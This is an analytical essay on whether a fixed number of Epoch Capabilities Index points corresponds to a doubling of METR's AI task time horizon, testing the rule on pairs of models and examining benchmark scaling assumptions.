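The same ten-point gain adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. Someone who followed only ARC-AGI scores would see more than twice as much progress as someone who followed only WeirdML.

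A benchmark's slope partly reflects how much its questions vary in difficulty, since a mixture of easy and hard questions makes scores rise gradually. It does not depend on task length, so it is not the slope of a success curve. Two benchmarks could have equal slopes even if one took people a minute per task and the other a week. The slopes therefore give no information about v, the difficulty per doubling of human time.

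Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone, with no assumptions about release dates or computing power. A system needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because scores near the extremes give little information about its exact position. Each system gets a range of plausible values, and Epoch publishes the mean and a 90% interval.

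These estimates have no natural unit, so Epoch shifts and scales them to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because these two scores are fixed, they have no uncertainty, and every other system's interval describes its position relative to them. An ECI point is therefore one-twentieth of the gap between these two systems. If Epoch had put GPT-5 at 170, the same evidence would have produced a rule of ten points per doubling.

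Without the index's arbitrary unit, the five-point rule amounts to two claims. The first is that GPT-5's horizon is 16 times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, which is four doublings over 20 points. The second is that equal gaps anywhere on the index correspond to equal numbers of doublings.

### Where the five points came from

Epoch AI gives this rule in its *FAQ* as an example of how other quantities need not rise in a straight line with the ECI. Epoch writes that a gain of 5 points "appeared to roughly correspond" to a doubling when it launched the index in 2025, but does not include the data behind this observation.

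The closest published analysis comes from the paper behind the index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted the same formula to 1,324 scores, covering 179 systems and 38 benchmarks. They then took the systems for which METR had published a horizon, about 26 of them, and fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon. They used a random 60% of these systems for the fit and kept the other 40% to test it. The line is

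horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

and its R² is 0.85. One doubling takes ln 2/3.69 ≈ 0.188 of the paper's capability units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 one of 2.65, so the 20 ECI points between the anchors correspond to 0.84 units. A doubling is then 0.188/0.84 × 20 ≈ 4.5 ECI points. The true figure may be slightly higher, because the paper's value for GPT-5 is for its high-effort setting and the ECI's original anchor was the medium one.

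The direction of the regression matters here, as it did for BRIDGE. Ho and colleagues predict horizons from capability. Predicting capability from horizons would give roughly 4.5 × 0.85 ≈ 3.8 points per doubling, so "about five" was a generous rounding even with 2025 data.

The relation between the index and METR's time horizons was fairly strong. Epoch confirmed in the discussion of its launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, that the index did not include METR's tasks, so the relation does not come from shared tasks. The index also predicted horizons better than most single benchmarks did. GPQA Diamond alone had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons less accurately than guessing the average for every system would have. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten systems.

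With an R² of 0.85, the prediction errors are still about 39% as large as the spread in the horizons. If that spread was two doublings, a typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.7.

### Testing the rule on pairs of systems

Both scales have changed since the launch. METR moved to a larger task suite and corrected its fitting procedure, while Epoch added systems and benchmarks and refitted the index. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, GPT-4 scores 126.2, GPT-5 is still at 150, and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155.0.

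METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) put Opus 4.6's at 11 hours 59 minutes. On these figures, each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to 4.0 ECI points from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 2.8 from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6. But the GPT-4 and GPT-5 horizons, unlike the one for Opus 4.6, predate METR's correction of March 2026.

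The correction tended to lengthen the horizons of weak systems and shorten those of strong ones. It cut Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 to 293 minutes, or 8%. GPT-5's horizon is shorter, so its cut was probably no larger. METR's largest cuts for recent systems were 20%, and the effect on early systems was smaller, which suggests that GPT-4's horizon rose by less than 20%. The table uses these limits to put every pair on the corrected basis.

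| Pair | ECI points gained | Doublings | Points per doubling | Rough 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 → GPT-5 | 23.8 | 5.5–5.9 | 4.0–4.3 | 3–5.5 |
| GPT-5 → Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.0 | 1.7–1.9 | 2.7–2.8 | 1.5–8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 3.9 | above 1.4, with no useful upper limit |

The ranges in the last column combine Epoch's intervals with METR's remark that horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two in both directions, and they treat all errors as independent. They may be too wide, because the systems attempted the same tasks and an unusually easy set would lengthen both horizons in a pair. But they may be too narrow for the newest systems, because the upper limit of METR's interval for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its estimate, and Opus 4.6 is even closer to the limit of what the task suite can measure.

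A constant of five lies within every range, so these pairs cannot rule it out, but all three estimates are below five and a constant of four fits better. Using the five-point rule and starting from GPT-4, a forecaster would have predicted a horizon of about 95 to 115 minutes for GPT-5, roughly half the measured value. Starting from GPT-5, the forecaster would have predicted about 7 hours for Opus 4.6 instead of 12.

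A handful of tasks can change the result for Opus 4.6. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and excluding them cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most systems' horizons change by only 5 to 10%. If GPT-5's horizon stayed at 214 minutes, the constant would rise from 2.8 to 4.9 points per doubling, almost exactly the five that the rule assumes. The drop comes mainly from the RE-Bench optimisation problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 86 to 100% of its attempts at four of them, compared with 0 to 50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is just very good at optimisation.

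ECI scores and time horizons are only loosely related. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are 0.03 points apart, yet Opus 4.5's horizon is about 40 to 50% longer, and no constant can convert a difference of essentially zero into half a doubling. Gemini 3 Pro scores 3 points higher than GPT-5, but Zhao's fits give it a slightly shorter horizon, so a constant calculated from that pair alone would be negative.

The uncertainty is more serious for the most capable models, where people most want to use the rule. Claude Fable 5, with an ECI of 162.5, is 7.5 points ahead of Opus 4.6. That lead implies a horizon of about 34 hours at five points per doubling, 41 hours at 4.2 and 82 hours at 2.7. We can't tell which is closest using METR's current suite, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

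### When the two trends speed up differently

The ECI and METR's horizon both began to rise faster in 2024, but by different amounts. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best systems gained about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, this was a 90% acceleration, while the growth of METR's horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024.

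If those figures were exact, the number of points per doubling would have risen by a factor of 1.9/1.4 ≈ 1.36, for example from 3.7 to 5. The pairs of systems in the table suggest that this number fell after GPT-5. Neither change is well established, because the dates of the two accelerations are estimates and the apparent fall depends heavily on Opus 4.6's horizon.

A later analysis instead separates reasoning models from other systems. In Epoch's September data, the index rises by 14 points a year for reasoning models and by 6 for the others. METR's estimate of one software doubling every 89 days implies 4.1 doublings a year, or 3.4 index points per doubling for reasoning models. A doubling every four months would give 4.7 points. Uncertainty about the software trend alone therefore covers most of the gap between the pairwise estimates and the rule of five points per doubling.

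Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked whether the acceleration also appears in other measures, comparing the ECI with the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML. For each measure, Epoch fitted several possible trends to early data and tested how well they predicted later systems. On all but the WeirdML index, one straight line for reasoning models and another for earlier systems described the data best, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast. The WeirdML index showed no acceleration.

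Epoch suggests that WeirdML may be the exception because it allows five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The evidence is limited because the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

If WeirdML progress stayed steady while the horizon sped up by a factor of two to three, each doubling of the horizon came to match only a third to a half as many WeirdML points as before. A forecaster using a constant measured on that index before reasoning models would then have predicted horizons that were far too short. Epoch also warns that the measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and it is easy to train models against those checks. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

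### Why domain indices cannot compare rates of progress

Epoch also publishes separate indices for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity, but Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explicitly rules out using them to measure how fast each domain is improving.

To calculate the mathematics index, Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed at their values from the general fit. It then re-estimates each system's capability from its mathematics scores alone and rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 score 130 and 150, as they do on the general index. A system with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a system with a general ECI of 160.

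A domain-specific index can reveal a system's strengths or a sudden jump in one domain. For example, Epoch estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend in cybersecurity. But the anchors are always 20 points apart, however much each domain improved between them, so two domains could have advanced at very different speeds and still have indices that rise at the same overall pace.

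Removing the final rescaling would not solve the problem, because the scale of a 2PL model can still stretch. As Ho and colleagues explain, any factor k leaves the predicted scores unchanged:

(α/k)(kC − kD) = α(C − D)

If a domain's capability scale is doubled and its benchmark slopes are halved, the domain appears to progress twice as fast. Both versions fit the benchmark scores equally well, so researchers have to choose a unit. Ho and colleagues fixed the slope of one benchmark at 1, while Epoch now sets the geometric mean of all the slopes to 1 before it applies the anchors.

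The general fit also removes differences in speed between domains. Suppose skill at mathematics really grows twice as fast as general capability, so that it equals 2C. On a mathematics benchmark with slope a and difficulty b, the log-odds are

a(2C − b) = 2a(C − b/2)

The general model allows only one capability per system, so it accounts for the faster growth by assigning the benchmark a steeper slope, 2a, and a difficulty of b/2. When Epoch reuses that slope in the mathematics index, it recovers C, which grows at the general pace. ARC-AGI's steep slope could similarly mean that its puzzles are uniform in difficulty, that AI systems have improved unusually fast at such puzzles, or both.

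Human times provide a unit that does not depend on this choice. If researchers measure several systems' horizons in a domain, they can count doublings per point of the general ECI without a separate ability scale. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, a gain of 5 ECI points, the horizon doubled about 2.6 times on the Project Euler puzzles and 1.5 times in Zhao's software fits. That is 1.9 points per doubling for Project Euler and 3.4 for software. Opus 4.6's Project Euler horizon is uncertain enough that about 3 points per doubling is also possible there, so this comparison is only weak evidence that the domains differ. Measuring the horizons of several systems in each domain could settle the question.

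The general ECI includes almost no security benchmarks, so Epoch adds 34 and fits the general and security benchmarks together before calculating the cybersecurity index. Because the anchors remain the same, this index also cannot show whether cybersecurity is improving faster than software.

### More than one kind of ability

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows that developers' systems have different patterns of strengths, so a single capability score is not enough. Most generations of Anthropic's Claude models have had a software index above their general ECI and a mathematics index below it. The mathematics gap may be closing, since it was less than one point for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

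Ho and colleagues had found a similar pattern by comparing actual scores with their model's predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires understanding images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the developers optimise for different skills.

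Such differences break a conversion constant in a simple way. Suppose an index is the average of a software ability and a knowledge ability, and METR's horizon doubles with every 5 points of software ability. Three new systems each gain 5 points on the index:

| Gain in software | Gain in knowledge | Gain on the index | Doublings of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
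| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The constant works only while developers improve both abilities in the usual proportion. This could explain why Opus 4.5 has a longer horizon than GPT-5 at the same ECI, since Claude models are relatively strong in software. But in an informal analysis of eight systems from 2025, using an index that gave more weight to agent tasks and hard reasoning, Anthropic's models had slightly shorter horizons than predicted.

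The clearest case against a single axis comes from adding people to the scale. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on expert science questions, while many AI systems do the reverse. One number per participant cannot describe both patterns. An extension of the ECI from the summer of 2026 therefore gives every participant four abilities, including nine groups of people ranging from average adults to committees of experts. Apart from an allowance for guessing, its form is

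log-odds of expected score = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d

where the θs are a participant's abilities, the a's are how much each ability counts on a benchmark, and d is the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agent work, and older question-answering tests. In late August 2026, the best AI systems were ahead of every human group in scientific knowledge and about level with skilled generalists in agent work, but they were still behind experts on abstract puzzles.

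The four-ability model predicted left-out scores much better than a version with one ability, but which four abilities to use is less certain. Only 6% of the possible combinations of participant and benchmark had a score, and at first repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The sets matched only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled groups at everything and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

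The most relevant result for converting between scales is the separation of scientific knowledge from agent work. METR's tasks require a system to act over many steps, so they probably depend more on agent work. A model that mainly improves at answering science questions could gain several ECI points without completing much longer software tasks.

### Are ECI points equal intervals?

Epoch AI's FAQ describes the ECI as linear, meaning that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis, who argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals, objects that the size of an ECI point comes from the statistical model's assumptions. The logistic curve determines how much capability a given improvement in score represents.

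On a logistic curve, going from 50% to 88% takes the same gain in capability as going from 88% to 98%. If the true curve follows a normal distribution, the second step is about 22% smaller than the first. If it follows a Cauchy distribution, which has much thicker tails, the second step is about six times as large as the first. Lewis considers the choice of curve a relatively minor problem, since it would change the gaps between individual systems more than the overall trend.

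Lewis's larger concern is that the ECI assumes every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the data determine the order of the systems but not the distances between them. Benchmarks also change as AI systems do, because people design them to distinguish between current models. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, and many of them test the mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning that reasoning models are good at. Part of the ECI's acceleration in 2024 might therefore come from the new tests.

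He suspects a similar effect in METR's suite. If its longer problems separate systems more sharply than its very short ones, progress will appear to speed up as systems move from the short problems to the longer ones. The ECI and METR's horizon could then have accelerated for the same artificial reason, so their agreement would be weaker evidence of a real change than it seems.

The main argument for a broad index is that it uses more varied evidence. In the discussion of the *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* post, one reader argued that if AI progress is linear, the ECI is more likely to show it than the logarithm of METR's horizon, because the index has much more data. Epoch replied that the ECI seems better suited to measuring the general pace of progress, while METR's measure is narrower but has a concrete meaning. Breadth protects against accidents like the few optimisation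 problems that changed Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. But it doesn't resolve Lewis's objection, because adding benchmarks that all rely on the same assumed curve cannot show that the curve is right.

The objection does not rule out a conversion constant, which needs only a straight-line relation between ECI points and doublings. But if that relation exists partly because both sets of tests changed in the same way in 2024, it could bend when either set changes again. Epoch adds benchmarks as old ones become too easy, and METR needs longer tasks to measure the newest systems. Whenever METR introduces a new suite, forecasters can check for a bend by including several older systems and recalculating the points per doubling from those systems alone.
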